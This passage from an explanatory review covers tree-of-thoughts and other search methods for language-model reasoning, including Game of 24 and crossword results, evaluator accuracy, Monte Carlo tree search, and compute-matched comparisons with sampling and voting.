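| 2, after 13 − 9 = 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4, 6 | Yes, 4 × 6 |
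| 2, after 13 − 9 = 4 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8, 10 | No |
| 3, after 10 − 4 = 6 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 | Solved |

An accurate evaluator would rate the first two proposals "sure" and 4 + 9 = 13 "impossible", and the program would drop the third. But the evaluator makes only a few quick attempts, so it might rate the numbers left by the third proposal, 10, 13 and 13, as "maybe". That mistake does little harm, because the program keeps five states and can discard this one later. Wrongly rating a good state "impossible" is worse, since the program may drop it permanently. In this example, the search keeps 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24, and the model writes the answer as (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24.

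The game is small enough for a short program to try every sequence of operations in a fraction of a second. Four numbers form 6 pairs, and each pair a and b gives at most six results: a + b, a × b, a − b, b − a, a ÷ b and b ÷ a. That allows at most 36 first steps. The three remaining numbers form 3 pairs, which allow at most 18 second steps, and the last two numbers allow at most 6 third steps. The total is at most 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 sequences.

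Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm of Thoughts*, called the Game of 24 a formidable challenge for language models because four numbers allow nearly 13,000 expressions. That count seems too high, since 24 orders of the numbers, 64 choices of three operations and 5 ways to place the brackets make 7,680. The game can be solved without a language model, but it is a useful test because the answer is easy to check and a bad first step can make it unreachable.

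### GPT-4's results on 100 games

Yao and colleagues took 1,362 games from a website that sorts them by how long people take to solve each one. In May 2023, they tested GPT-4 on games 901 to 1,000, which are relatively hard. The direct and chain-of-thought prompts each contained five worked examples, and their scores are averages over 100 samples per game.

| Method | Games solved (%) |
|---|---|
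| Direct answer | 7.3 |
| Chain of thought | 4.0 |
| Self-consistency, 100 chains | 9.0 |
| Direct answer, up to 10 revisions | 27 |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33 |
| Best of 100 chains of thought | 49 |
| Tree of thoughts, breadth 1 | 45 |
| Tree of thoughts, breadth 5 | 74 |

The 74% and 4% success rates in the paper's abstract compare a long search with a single attempt. By the paper's token counts, the tree generated about 80 times as much text as one chain. A fairer baseline is best-of-n, which samples n complete answers and uses a checker to pick the best. With 100 chains, it solved 49% of the games. Yao and colleagues treated this as an oracle because it requires knowing which attempt is right, but in this game a program can check each attempt by evaluating the equation. The tree still solved 25 more games out of 100, a difference too large to be due to chance.

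The best-of-100 figure also shows that some games were much harder for GPT-4 than others. If every chain had a 4% chance of success on every game, at least one chain in 100 would succeed on about 98% of games. The actual figure was 49%, so GPT-4 must have almost never written a correct chain on many of the games. About 60% of the chains had already failed after the first equation. Self-consistency couldn't help much, because the correct answer was seldom the most common one.

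Much of the tree's advantage remained even when the program kept no alternatives. At breadth 1, it keeps only the best state at each step and so follows a single path, yet it solved 45% of the games. Listing several possible equations and rating them before choosing was apparently far better than writing one equation after another. Keeping five states raised the success rate by another 29 percentage points.

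The tree cost $0.74 per game, compared with $0.47 for 100 chains, so these scores don't compare the methods at equal cost. The paper's token counts can't all be right, because they give the tree fewer generated tokens than the chains (5,500 compared with 6,700) and fewer prompt tokens (1,400 compared with 2,200), which would make it cheaper. Sel and colleagues give 13,900 prompt tokens for the tree, so the 1,400 is probably a misprint for 14,000. A high number makes sense because each request for thoughts or ratings repeats the instructions and examples.

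Fricke, Malberg and Groh (2026), in *Framework of Thoughts*, reran the method on the same 100 games with GPT-4o, a cheaper model, and solved 63%. Tuning the search settings on 200 other games raised this to 66%. That is still below the original 74%, but both the model and the code had changed, so the reason is unclear. Before tuning, the rerun cost about 30 cents per game. Each game took 31 seconds with independent requests sent in parallel, and would have taken 13 minutes with one request at a time.

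Yao and colleagues also tested the older GPT-3.5 in each role. When GPT-3.5 both proposed and rated thoughts, tree of thoughts solved 19% of the games, even with two examples added to the proposal prompt. GPT-4's proposals with GPT-3.5's ratings reached 64%, while GPT-3.5's proposals with GPT-4's ratings reached 31%. They concluded that generating thoughts was the bottleneck in this game. That is plausible, because good ratings don't help if the model never proposes a correct step. It may not hold for problems where the evaluator judges partial solutions less accurately.

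### Crosswords, writing and easier questions

The crosswords had five clues across and five down, on a grid of 25 letters. Yao and colleagues tested depth-first search on 20 of them. At each state, GPT-4 proposed words for the remaining clues and gave its confidence in each, and the program tried the most promising first. A second prompt checked whether each unfilled clue could still fit the letters on the grid. If the model rated any clue "impossible", the program abandoned that branch and went back. It stopped after 100 steps and returned the fullest grid it had reached, or the earliest if several tied.

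| Method | Letters correct (%) | Words correct (%) | Games solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38.7 | 14 | 0 |
| Chain of thought | 40.6 | 15.6 | 1 |
| Tree of thoughts | 78 | 60 | 20 |
| Tree, returning the best grid it visited | 82.4 | 67.5 | 35 |
| Tree, without dropping "impossible" branches | 65.4 | 41.5 | 5 |
| Tree, without backtracking | 54.6 | 20 | 5 |

The last three rows each show results with one part of the method changed, to test how much that part matters. The search visited complete solutions to 7 of the 20 games but returned only 4 of them, so the rule for choosing the final grid picked the wrong one in the other 3.

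Dropping "impossible" branches helped on average, but it also removed some correct solutions. For example, GPT-4 treated the obsolete word "agend" as a misspelling of "agenda". Without pruning, the search found complete solutions to four games, including three that the search with pruning had failed to solve within 100 steps. However, it returned only one of the four as its answer.

The low score without backtracking is harder to interpret because that version could also overwrite words already on the grid, and it stopped after 20 steps instead of 100. The shorter search may explain some of the drop from 60% to 20% of words correct.

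In the writing task, GPT-4 received four random sentences and had to write a coherent passage of four paragraphs, each ending with one of them. With tree of thoughts, GPT-4 wrote five plans, voted five times on which was best, wrote five passages from the winning plan and voted again. GPT-4 then scored the passages for coherence from 1 to 10. Tree of thoughts averaged 7.56, compared with 6.93 for chain of thought, which used a single plan and passage, and 6.19 for a direct answer. Some members of the research team compared 100 pairs of tree-of-thoughts and chain-of-thought passages without knowing which method had produced each one. They preferred the tree-of-thoughts passage in 41 pairs and the chain-of-thought passage in 21, and found the other 38 similar.

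This is weaker evidence than the Game of 24. GPT-4 both selected the tree's passages and scored them, so the scores may be high partly because the same model chose the passages. The human comparison supports the same order, but a simpler method scored slightly higher than the tree on GPT-4's ratings. When the model repeatedly revised a directly written passage, the average score rose from 6.19 to 7.67. Revising the tree's passages as well raised their average to 7.91. The tree cost $0.32 per passage, compared with $0.07 for a single plan and passage.

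Yao and colleagues also tried a general-purpose version on 100 questions each from GSM8K and StrategyQA. GPT-4 wrote five strategies and voted for one, then wrote five solutions and voted again. On GSM8K it scored 90%, compared with 86% for chain of thought and 51% for direct answers. On StrategyQA the three scores were 83%, 82% and 73%. The method beat chain of thought by four questions on GSM8K and one on StrategyQA, and both differences could easily be chance. The results don't include a self-consistency baseline, so even a real gain might come from writing and comparing several solutions rather than from the tree. Yao and colleagues recommended the method for tasks where chain of thought struggles, and acknowledged that GPT-4 didn't need it for many others.

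### The method as classical search

Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, described the method in terms that researchers on automated planning have used for decades. A search problem has a starting state, a successor function that lists the states reachable in one step, and a goal test that recognises a solution. Many algorithms rank a state s by

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

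where g(s) is the cost of reaching s and h(s), the heuristic, estimates the cost of getting from s to a solution. A heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates that remaining cost. With an admissible heuristic, the well-known algorithm A* finds a cheapest solution whenever one exists, under some mild conditions.

In tree of thoughts, the model's proposals replace the successor function and its ratings replace the heuristic h. The ratings usually estimate the chance of success, so higher is better, whereas a lower h is better in the classical formula. Sharon suggests converting a probability of success p into a cost with −log p. The path cost g doesn't matter in the Game of 24 because every solution takes three operations.

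Sharon classes Yao and colleagues' Game of 24 search as beam search, which keeps a fixed number of states at each level and never returns to one it has dropped. The search that produced the 74% result didn't backtrack, although the paper's abstract lists backtracking among the method's abilities. Of the searches for the three main tasks, only the one for crosswords backtracked.

Sharon lists 12 applications of tree search to language models, and none of them computes its heuristic from an explicit model of the problem. Any heuristic they use comes from a trained model's estimates, which can be too high or too low, so the guarantee for A* doesn't apply. In the Game of 24, a program could give exact ratings by trying every remaining operation, but that would solve the game without the language model.

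The search can also fail, whatever its breadth, because the model never proposes the right step. A classical successor function would list all 36 possible first steps, but the model writes only some of them and may write different ones if prompted again.

The program can also waste work by reaching the same position twice. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, calculating 13 − 9 and then 10 − 4 leaves 4 and 6, and so does the reverse order. Classical algorithms detect such duplicates, but Sharon notes that this is difficult when a position is a piece of text. In the Game of 24, Fricke and colleagues saved money by storing the model's outputs and reusing them when the same request came up again. This cut the cost by 15% within a single game, and by 46% when they also reused outputs across games.

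### Other ways to organise the search

Long (2023) proposed a similar method in *Large Language Model Guided Tree-of-Thought*, published in the same month as Yao and colleagues' paper and under almost the same name. The main difference, according to *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts* (2024), is that Long's system uses a separate checker to judge partial solutions. This checker can be a set of programmed rules or a trained network. The language model only proposes the next step, and a controller decides whether to continue from there or go back.

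Long tested this with GPT-3.5-turbo on small Sudoku puzzles, in which every row and column must contain each digit once. The checker applied those rules exactly. The controller went back one step if the grid broke a rule or if it had already tried more than five continuations from the same grid. This system solved all ten 3×3 puzzles, nine of ten 4×4 puzzles and eight of ten 5×5 puzzles. Prompts with worked examples solved about half of the 4×4 and 5×5 puzzles. Those prompts had no checker and couldn't use up to 100 rounds per puzzle as the tree system could, so the test can't separate the benefit of the tree from that of the checker or the extra attempts.

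Besta, Blach and colleagues (2023), in *Graph of Thoughts*, let separate lines of work join up again. In a tree, each state continues from one earlier state, so the program can choose between two branches but can't combine them. A graph allows a thought to draw on several earlier ones. Fricke and colleagues describe how this works for sorting a list of 128 digits:

1. The program splits the list into eight short lists.
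2. The model sorts each short list several times, and the program keeps the best version.
3. The model merges neighbouring lists in pairs, again with several attempts at each merge, until one list remains.
4. The model tries to repair any mistakes in the full list.

The tree version has the model sort the whole list several times, keeps the best result and asks the model to correct it. Besta and colleagues reported that the graph improved sorting quality by 62% over tree of thoughts and reduced costs by more than 31%. In Fricke and colleagues' rerun with GPT-3.5-turbo, the average number of mistakes fell by about 31%, from 18.4 with the tree to 12.7 with the graph, and the cost per list fell from 15.9 cents to 5.0 cents. Part of the advantage probably comes from giving the model short lists, which are easier to sort, but the graph lets the program put the sorted pieces back together. As with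 the Game of 24, an ordinary program can sort the list perfectly.

Sel and colleagues removed the outside program in their method, Algorithm of Thoughts. The worked examples in the prompt show a whole search, including dead ends, and the model writes a similar search in one output. In one example, the goal is to make 24 from 8, 6, 4 and 4. The search tries several first operations, lists what the remaining numbers could make after each, and moves on when nothing gives 24. The third attempt, 8 − 6 = 2, leaves 4, 4 and 2, which lead to 4 + 2 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24. The model has to keep track of the branches in its own text, and no program ensures that it follows the search it describes.

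On the same 100 games, GPT-4 solved 71% this way, with one request per game and about 1,000 generated tokens. Sel and colleagues reported 69% for tree of thoughts, which needed about 109 requests and 5,500 generated tokens. Yao and colleagues had reported 74% for tree of thoughts, so the two methods probably performed about equally well, but the single output used far fewer requests and tokens. In some games GPT-4 found a solution but kept searching or wrote the final expression wrongly. Counting those as solved raised its score from 71% to 78%.

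The crossword comparison has a similar problem. Sel and colleagues report that Algorithm of Thoughts got 52% of words right, compared with 46.5% for tree of thoughts. They say they took the 46.5% from the original tree-of-thoughts paper, but that paper gives 60%.

The method also worked with other large models of the time, solving 68% of the games with Claude 3 and 55% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-3.5-turbo solved only 3%, the same as with ordinary chain of thought. Sel and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5-turbo further, using either 900 ordinary chains of thought or 900 written searches. Its score rose to 12% with the chains and 63% with the searches. The weaker model could evidently learn to search within its own text, though a few examples in the prompt had not been enough.

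## Tests of branching search at matched cost

Tree of thoughts beat single chains on the Game of 24, but it also generated far more text. Several later studies tested whether a model would do better if it used that computation to write several complete chains, with a vote or a checker to choose among them. The results depend heavily on how accurately the evaluator rates what the model has written.

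### Valid steps that lead nowhere

Branching is useful if a model tends to choose a wrong step when a better one was available. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, found this pattern in text-davinci-002. One program generated small logic puzzles, each with a single correct proof. Another translated the model's written steps into formal logic and checked them one by one.

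In one puzzle, Fae is a cat, all cats are carnivores, all carnivores are mammals, and no carnivore is herbivorous. The model has to decide whether the statement "Fae is not herbivorous" is true. If it writes that Fae is a carnivore and then that Fae is a mammal, both steps follow from the facts, but the second leads away from the goal. Saparov and He call the second step misleading.

Many of the puzzles used invented categories such as "wumpus", so the model couldn't rely on what it knew about real animals. On invented puzzles that took five deductions, about 93% of the model's steps were valid. (The paper gives 93.2% both for all valid steps and for valid steps that skipped nothing and stayed on the correct proof. Both figures can't be right, because together they would mean that no valid step was misleading.) Even so, accuracy fell to chance when the puzzle listed its facts in the reverse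 of the order the proof needed.

In the wrong proofs, the model first left the correct path far more often through a misleading step than through an invalid one. It sometimes returned to the path, but this became less likely the longer it had been off it. The finding also held with self-consistency, and with worked examples that showed a search backing out of dead ends.

A misleading step is true, so a state evaluator that only checks for errors will approve it. To fix the failure that Saparov and He found, the evaluator has to judge whether a step helps.

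### A worked comparison

A made-up example shows how much depends on that judgement. Suppose a problem takes three steps and each step that the model proposes is right with probability 0.3. A single chain then succeeds in 0.3³, or 2.7%, of cases. A tree proposes five options at each step and keeps one. At least one of the five is right with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.832. If e is the probability that the evaluator keeps a right proposal when there is one, then:

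P(tree succeeds) = (0.832 × e)³

The tree succeeds in 42% of cases when e is 90%, but in only 7% when e is 50%, because the evaluator has to choose well three times in a row. Picking at random would give an e of 36%, so 50% is only a little better than guessing.

The tree writes 15 steps in total, enough for five complete chains. If a perfect checker examines the finished chains, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (1 − 0.027)⁵, or 13%. The tree's success rate is therefore well above that of the five chains with the better evaluator and below it with the worse one.

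That comparison leaves out the evaluator's calls. The table includes them, assuming that rating a proposal takes as much compute as writing one. It shows how many chains the tree's total compute could generate, and how good the evaluator must be for the tree to match them.

| What the cost includes | Complete chains for the same cost | Chance that one is right | Value of e at which the tree matches it |
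|---|---|---|---|
| Writing steps only | 5 | 13% | 61% |
| Writing, and one rating per proposal | 10 | 24% | 75% |
| Writing, and three ratings per proposal | 20 | 42% | 90% |

Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each Game of 24 proposal three times, as in the last row. However, the example favors the chains by giving them a perfect checker, which most questions don't have. It also favors them by assuming that every chain has the same independent chance of success, which wasn't true of GPT-4's chains in that game.

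Many published comparisons also leave out part of the cost. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey of the field, propose that researchers report the computation for generating, rating and verifying separately. Their approximation for the total is

C ≈ 2 × P₁ × T₁ + 2 × P₂ × T₂ + V

where P₁ and T₁ are the generating model's parameters and tokens, P₂ and T₂ are the evaluator's, and V is the cost of any outside check, such as running a program. On this measure, using a much smaller model as the evaluator makes ratings cheap, but only helps if the small model rates accurately enough.

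### How accurate the evaluator has to be

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) measured how accurate the scorer must be for tree search to be useful. It compared tree search with re-ranking, which is best-of-n with a model as the scorer. CodeLlama-13B, an open code model, wrote Python programs for GSM8K problems and database queries for two question sets, Spider and Bird.

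The researchers began with a simulated evaluator that had access to the correct answer. They set its accuracy by choosing how often it returned the true score rather than the reverse. Re-ranking results improved steadily as accuracy rose. Tree search did worse than re-ranking at every accuracy up to 80%, then improved sharply and overtook it at about 90%.

They then tested real evaluators on pairs of programs, one right and one wrong. The table shows how often each evaluator scored the right program higher. Guessing would give 50%.

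| Evaluator | Spider (%) | Bird (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2 | 49.4 | 62.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.0 | 64.3 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.5 | 76.2 | 93.8 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, shown the program's output | 90.0 | 89.2 | 76.5 |
| CodeLlama-13B, trained to judge queries and shown their output | 88.5 | 85.1 | – |

Running the queries helped a lot on the database questions. In 25 of 50 sampled Bird pairs that CodeLlama-13B had judged wrongly, it had preferred a query that couldn't run.

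The improved evaluators still didn't give tree search an advantage. With the trained CodeLlama-13B, tree search answered 67.5% of the Spider questions correctly, compared with 70.3% for re-ranking, and 21.7% of the Bird questions, compared with 23.7%. It also took about 266 seconds per Bird question, compared with 16 for re-ranking. On GSM8K, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the evaluator, tree search scored 51.0% and re-ranking 47.6%. That difference could easily be chance, because tree search was so slow that Chen and colleagues ran it on only 100 of their 500 problems.

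They also looked at 28 Spider questions that re-ranking answered correctly and tree search did not. In 17 of them the evaluator scored a wrong program above a right one, and in the other 11 the search stopped before finding a right one. Once a wrong partial program received a high score, the search tended to stay with it and explored little else.

Chen and colleagues concluded that language models were not yet accurate enough as evaluators to make tree search worthwhile. Their results support this well for GPT-3.5-Turbo and CodeLlama. But GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as an evaluator reached 93.8% on GSM8K, above the 90% threshold, and they left it out of the full search because it was too expensive. With perfect ratings, tree search reached 76.2% accuracy on Spider, compared with 71.0% for re-ranking, so a good enough evaluator can make the search worthwhile, at least if speed doesn't matter.

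Much of the slowness came from having the model finish each partial program and then rating the finished versions. In early trials the researchers had tried rating the partial programs directly, but the models struggled. Tree of thoughts relies on such direct ratings, which may be more accurate in the Game of 24, where the evaluator rates two or three remaining numbers, than on half a program.

### Monte Carlo tree search

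Chen and colleagues' method is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which researchers first developed for computer Go. It later became a core part of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. The searches in the original tree-of-thoughts experiments rated a state when they reached it and didn't revise the rating. Monte Carlo tree search updates its estimates as it learns how different continuations turn out. In an earlier survey by many of the same researchers, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, describe the version for language models, which has no opponent. It repeats four phases:

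1. Selection: starting from the question, the program follows the tree downwards, choosing the step with the highest selection score at each state.
2. Expansion: when it reaches a state with no continuations yet, the model proposes some and the program adds them to the tree.
3. Simulation: the model continues from a new state to a complete answer, which receives a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
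4. Backpropagation: the program goes back up the path and updates the average reward and the number of visits for every step on it.

The selection score of step a at state s is

Q(s, a) + c × √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the estimated reward for that step, N(s) is the number of visits to the state, N(s, a) is the number of times the program has chosen the step there, and c is a constant. The second term is large for steps that the program has rarely tried. For example, suppose that c is 1 and the program has visited a state 10 times. It chose one step 7 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and another 3 times, with an average of 0.5. Their scores are about 1.17 and 1.38, so the program tries the second step next, even though its average is lower.

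All this makes the method expensive. *Deliberate Reasoning in Language Models as Structure-Aware Planning* (2024) compares several methods on GSM8K with LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta:

| Method | Tokens per problem | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One chain, zero-shot | 170 | 76.9 |
| Vote over 32 chains | 5,200 | 87.3 |
| Tree of thoughts | 10,800 | 83.0 |
| RAP, a Monte Carlo tree search | 18,600 | 86.2 |
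| SWAP without its search | 310 | 80.1 |
| SWAP | 12,400 | 92.6 |

Tree of thoughts used twice as many tokens as the vote and scored 4.3 points lower. RAP used more than three times as many tokens as the vote and scored slightly below it. SWAP, the paper's own method, beat the vote, but it also trains the model further on worked solutions. The comparison doesn't include a vote over chains from that trained model, so it is unclear how much of SWAP's advantage a vote could have matched.

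### Whether accuracy grows with the budget

A longer search gives an evaluator that makes mistakes more chances to make them. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a larger budget helps, using Llama2-7B, an older Meta model that they had first trained on each task. Their standard search followed the design of AlphaZero, in which a trained value network estimates the reward, so no simulation is needed. They compared it with a modified search, ReSCALE, and with best-of-32, which used the same value network to choose among 32 complete solutions. The accuracies for the two searches are averages over several settings.

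| Method and budget | GSM8K tokens | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Game of 24 tokens | Game of 24 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, small | 500–2,000 | 56.0 | 200–2,000 | 74.4 |
| Standard, medium | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7 | 2,000–4,000 | 84.3 |
| Standard, large | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6 | 4,000–6,000 | 82.9 |
| ReSCALE, small | 500–2,000 | 55.1 | 200–2,000 | 71.6 |
| ReSCALE, medium | 6,000–8,000 | 57.9 | 2,000–4,000 | 83.4 |
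| ReSCALE, large | 16,000–18,000 | 58.4 | 4,000–6,000 | 85.3 |
| Best-of-32 | 3,500 | 53.4 | 2,500 | 54.1 |

The standard search's accuracy on GSM8K fell when its budget more than doubled from medium to large. Its accuracy also fell on the Game of 24, but only by 1.4 points, close to the variation between settings.

Ugadiarov and colleagues found that, in trees that led to wrong answers, the standard search had spent most of its visits on a few steps. The search also tends to choose the most visited step, so a step that looked good early could win because the search kept returning to it. ReSCALE spreads the visits more evenly with a procedure called sequential halving. With 8 candidate steps and 24 simulations, it gives each candidate one simulation and drops the worst four, gives the remaining four two simulations each and drops two, then gives the last two four each and keeps the better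 one. ReSCALE also adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the candidates' log probabilities at the start, so that it doesn't always begin with the steps the model rates most probable. Removing sequential halving lowered GSM8K accuracy by 4.7%, and removing the noise lowered it by 1.7%.

With these changes, accuracy did grow with the budget, but slowly on GSM8K, where at least eight times as many tokens added 3.3 points. The Game of 24 result is much stronger, with both searches solving about 30 percentage points more of the games than best-of-32 for roughly the same number of tokens. This comparison may favour the tree searches somewhat, because the paper describes them as using the task's actual reward once a solution is complete, while best-of-32 relied on the value network. Best-of-32 would probably have scored higher if it had also used the actual reward.

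In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) examined two newer search methods on Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. They limited each problem to 3,000, 5,000, 8,000 or 10,000 generated tokens, and recorded why each search stopped and whether its answer was right. One of their tests was Math500, a set of 500 mathematics problems of varied difficulty.

DPTS, a Monte Carlo method, often ran out of tokens before completing a candidate answer. With 3,000 tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model completed no candidate on 74% of the Math500 problems, and with 10,000 tokens it completed none on 31%. The search had spread its tokens over many partial solutions before it had useful estimates of their value. Accuracy improved with the budget, rising from 23.4% to 45.5% for the smaller model.

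SSDP, by contrast, ran out of states to extend, so it used about 2,000 tokens on average whether the limit was 3,000 or 10,000. It saves tokens by merging steps that look similar, but it permanently discards the unexplored continuations of the steps it merges away. On GSM8K with the smaller model, it ran out of states on 1,308 of 1,319 problems, and accuracy was only about 24%. Mahila and colleagues suggest that the smaller model's internal representations of different steps lie closer together, so a fixed similarity threshold merges steps that are really different.

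They compared the two searches only with each other and not with plain sampling, which is a serious gap. SSDP solved 56.6% of GSM8K problems with the 8-billion-parameter model, but LLaMA3-8B-Instruct solved 76.9% with a single chain of about 170 tokens in the earlier comparison. The models and prompts differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they make it doubtful that SSDP would beat a few ordinary chains.

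Weak baselines are common in this research. The 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues reports that Monte Carlo methods routinely gain 10% to 40% over greedy decoding in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Greedy decoding makes only one attempt, so these gains don't show that a tree beats several chains given the same compute. The survey recommends re-ranking or a small vote when the evaluator is unreliable, the problem is easy, or checking uses most of the available compute.

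### Search inside a single chain

A model can also learn to search in its own text, as GPT-3.5-turbo did after training on written searches. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a small model from scratch to do this using Countdown, a generalised Game of 24 in which the player combines numbers to reach a given target.

The researchers had simple search programs play the game and turned each search into one string, including wrong turns and returns to earlier states. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, reports a training set of 500,000 searches, only 57% of which reached the target. Training on these strings still gave 25% higher accuracy than training on only the shortest correct solutions, which contain no examples of what to do after a mistake.

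Gandhi and colleagues then trained the model further to improve its results. It solved 36% of the problems that had previously gone unsolved, including some that none of the original search programs could solve, so it had learned to do more than copy those programs. The evidence comes from one arithmetic game with exact rules, so it doesn't show that the same training would work for open-ended questions.

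A follow-up, *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), uses failed searches. It finds where a search missed the next step of a known solution, inserts that step, removes the rest of the search and lets the model continue from there. The result still resembles the model's own search, so the model learns from it more easily than from a perfect solution.

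Developers of reasoning models mostly want this behaviour on all kinds of problems, for which nobody has a simple search program to copy. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried Monte Carlo tree search while developing its reasoning model R1. The plan resembled AlphaZero's training, in which the network learns from the better moves that search finds, which then improves the next search. DeepSeek prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags, and a value model guided a search over those steps.

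*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives two reasons why this didn't scale. Chess has a fairly well-defined set of moves, but the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so the search can cover only a tiny part of them. The value model also guides every step, so its mistakes directly lower the quality of the search's output. The company also had trouble with models that score individual steps. It found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and the benefit of these models was small compared with the computation they added to training.

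DeepSeek instead used reinforcement learning on complete attempts. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), R1-Zero, the first version of R1, learned from rules that checked its answers and format, without human-written reasoning to imitate. This approach doesn't require scoring half-finished solutions.

DeepSeek couldn't keep improving its model by training it on the results of its own searches. This failure in training shouldn't be taken as evidence against search in general, because *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that Monte Carlo tree search can improve a model's answers when paired with a good value model.

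### Outside search on a reasoning model

A reasoning model already explores alternatives in its own text, so an external tree search may repeat that work. Hamm and Ajanovic (2026), in *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, tested this with Qwen3-14B, an open model with built-in reasoning that users can switch on or off. Their main test was Blocksworld, a planning puzzle in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time.

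When the model had to write a whole plan at once, it solved 3 of 50 puzzles with its reasoning off and 23 with it on. A depth-first tree with reasoning on solved 47, using an average of 330,000 tokens per puzzle. The improvement can't be attributed to outside search alone, because the two tests weren't equivalent. The tree was tested only on puzzles with solutions of eight steps or fewer, because deeper searches used too many tokens. The researchers had also added a hint to the tree's prompt about the difference between picking a block up from the table and taking it off another block. Before they added it, the tree hadn't solved any puzzles.

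A fair comparison would also have given the model several attempts without the tree. At a success rate of 46%, five independent attempts would include a correct Blocksworld plan about 95% of the time, and a program could find it by checking each plan. The real figure would be lower because some puzzles are harder than others, but repeated attempts could plausibly account for much of the tree's advantage.

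Hamm and Ajanovic mainly wanted to reduce the number of tokens the tree search used. They used the model to check whether each new state differed from those already visited, and dropped those that didn't. This cut token use from 330,000 to 18,000, but also reduced the number of solved puzzles from 47 to 42. On a second planning task, about moving packages by truck and plane, it cut token use from 69,000 to 9,000 and raised the number of solved puzzles from 47 to 48.

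Most of the saving came from recognising duplicates. In a separate test, the model with reasoning turned on judged all 50 states correctly when most of the states to be dropped were repeats, but at most 1 of 50 when none were. On difficult problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, the depth-first tree used 9,000 tokens without the method and 10,000 with it. Searches in mathematics probably reach the same state less often than searches that move blocks around.

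Larger models needed tree search less. GPT-4o solved 6 of 10 Blocksworld puzzles directly, and GPT-5 solved every one it was given, so Hamm and Ajanovic wrote that testing GPT-5 properly would require harder problems. In all of these comparisons, the models that generated the trees had between 3 billion and 14 billion parameters, so the results give little idea of how much external search would help the largest reasoning models on problems they still fail.

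For puzzles with exact rules, search can use far fewer model calls. In *Thought of Search*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) had the model write the search code instead of calling the model at every node. In the Game of 24, such code can try every sequence of operations without calling the model again. The approach doesn't suit tasks such as writing a coherent passage, where nobody can write exact code for what counts as a good next step.

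## Pooled results on where written reasoning helps and where it hurts

Most of the experiments described so far used arithmetic, puzzles or planning, where one wrong step can spoil the answer. A method that doubles a score on word problems may do nothing for a question about history, so researchers have pooled published comparisons and tested many tasks and models to find out how far the gains extend.

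### What 110 papers reported

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) started with all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences, one on machine learning and two on language processing. They kept the 516 that mentioned chain of thought at least twice, then looked for papers that tested the same model on the same dataset with and without written steps. This left 110 papers, with 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. They excluded systems that use outside tools, models specially trained on chains of thought, and methods that call the model several times, such as self-consistency and tree of thoughts. When a paper reported results for several prompts, they took the best result with written steps and the best without.

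Written steps raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking objects), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Scores in these three categories averaged 56.9% with steps and 45.5% without. Scores in the other categories, including commonsense, expert knowledge, reading comprehension and text classification, averaged 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without.

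Some datasets outside the three categories also showed large gains. The largest was on BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed collection with many arithmetic and logic problems. One of its tasks looks like a test of spatial reasoning, but the model mostly has to count steps. Sprague and colleagues point out similar hidden calculation or logic in several other exceptions, though not all. Their explanation is reasonable for BIG-Bench Hard, but it came after the results, and one can find a little counting or combining in almost any task.

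Pooling can't correct for selective publication. Researchers may leave out comparisons in which written steps made no difference, which would inflate the average benefit. Published results could also understate the benefit, because many researchers use chain of thought as a baseline for a new method and have little reason to make that baseline strong.

Another problem is that the two methods use different amounts of computation. Sprague and colleagues say that a fair test would give both the same amount, for example by combining the answers to several direct prompts. Combining answers could plausibly cancel a gain of 0.7 points, but probably not the gains in mathematics. In Wang and Zhou's GSM8K tests, a vote over ten ordinary samples helped far less than a single chain of reasoning prompted by "Let's think step by step".

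### New tests on 20 datasets

Sprague and colleagues also ran their own experiments on 20 datasets with 14 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They published the results for every dataset, so selective publication is less of a concern here. With the direct prompt, they told the models to answer immediately and checked that answers appeared near the start of the output. The table shows average accuracy across the models, without worked examples in the prompt.

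| Kind of question | Direct answer (%) | With steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3 | 60.3 |
| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 |
| Mathematical | 22.6 | 50.2 |

"Soft reasoning" means questions in ordinary language that take more than a simple inference, such as murder mysteries and law-school admission questions.

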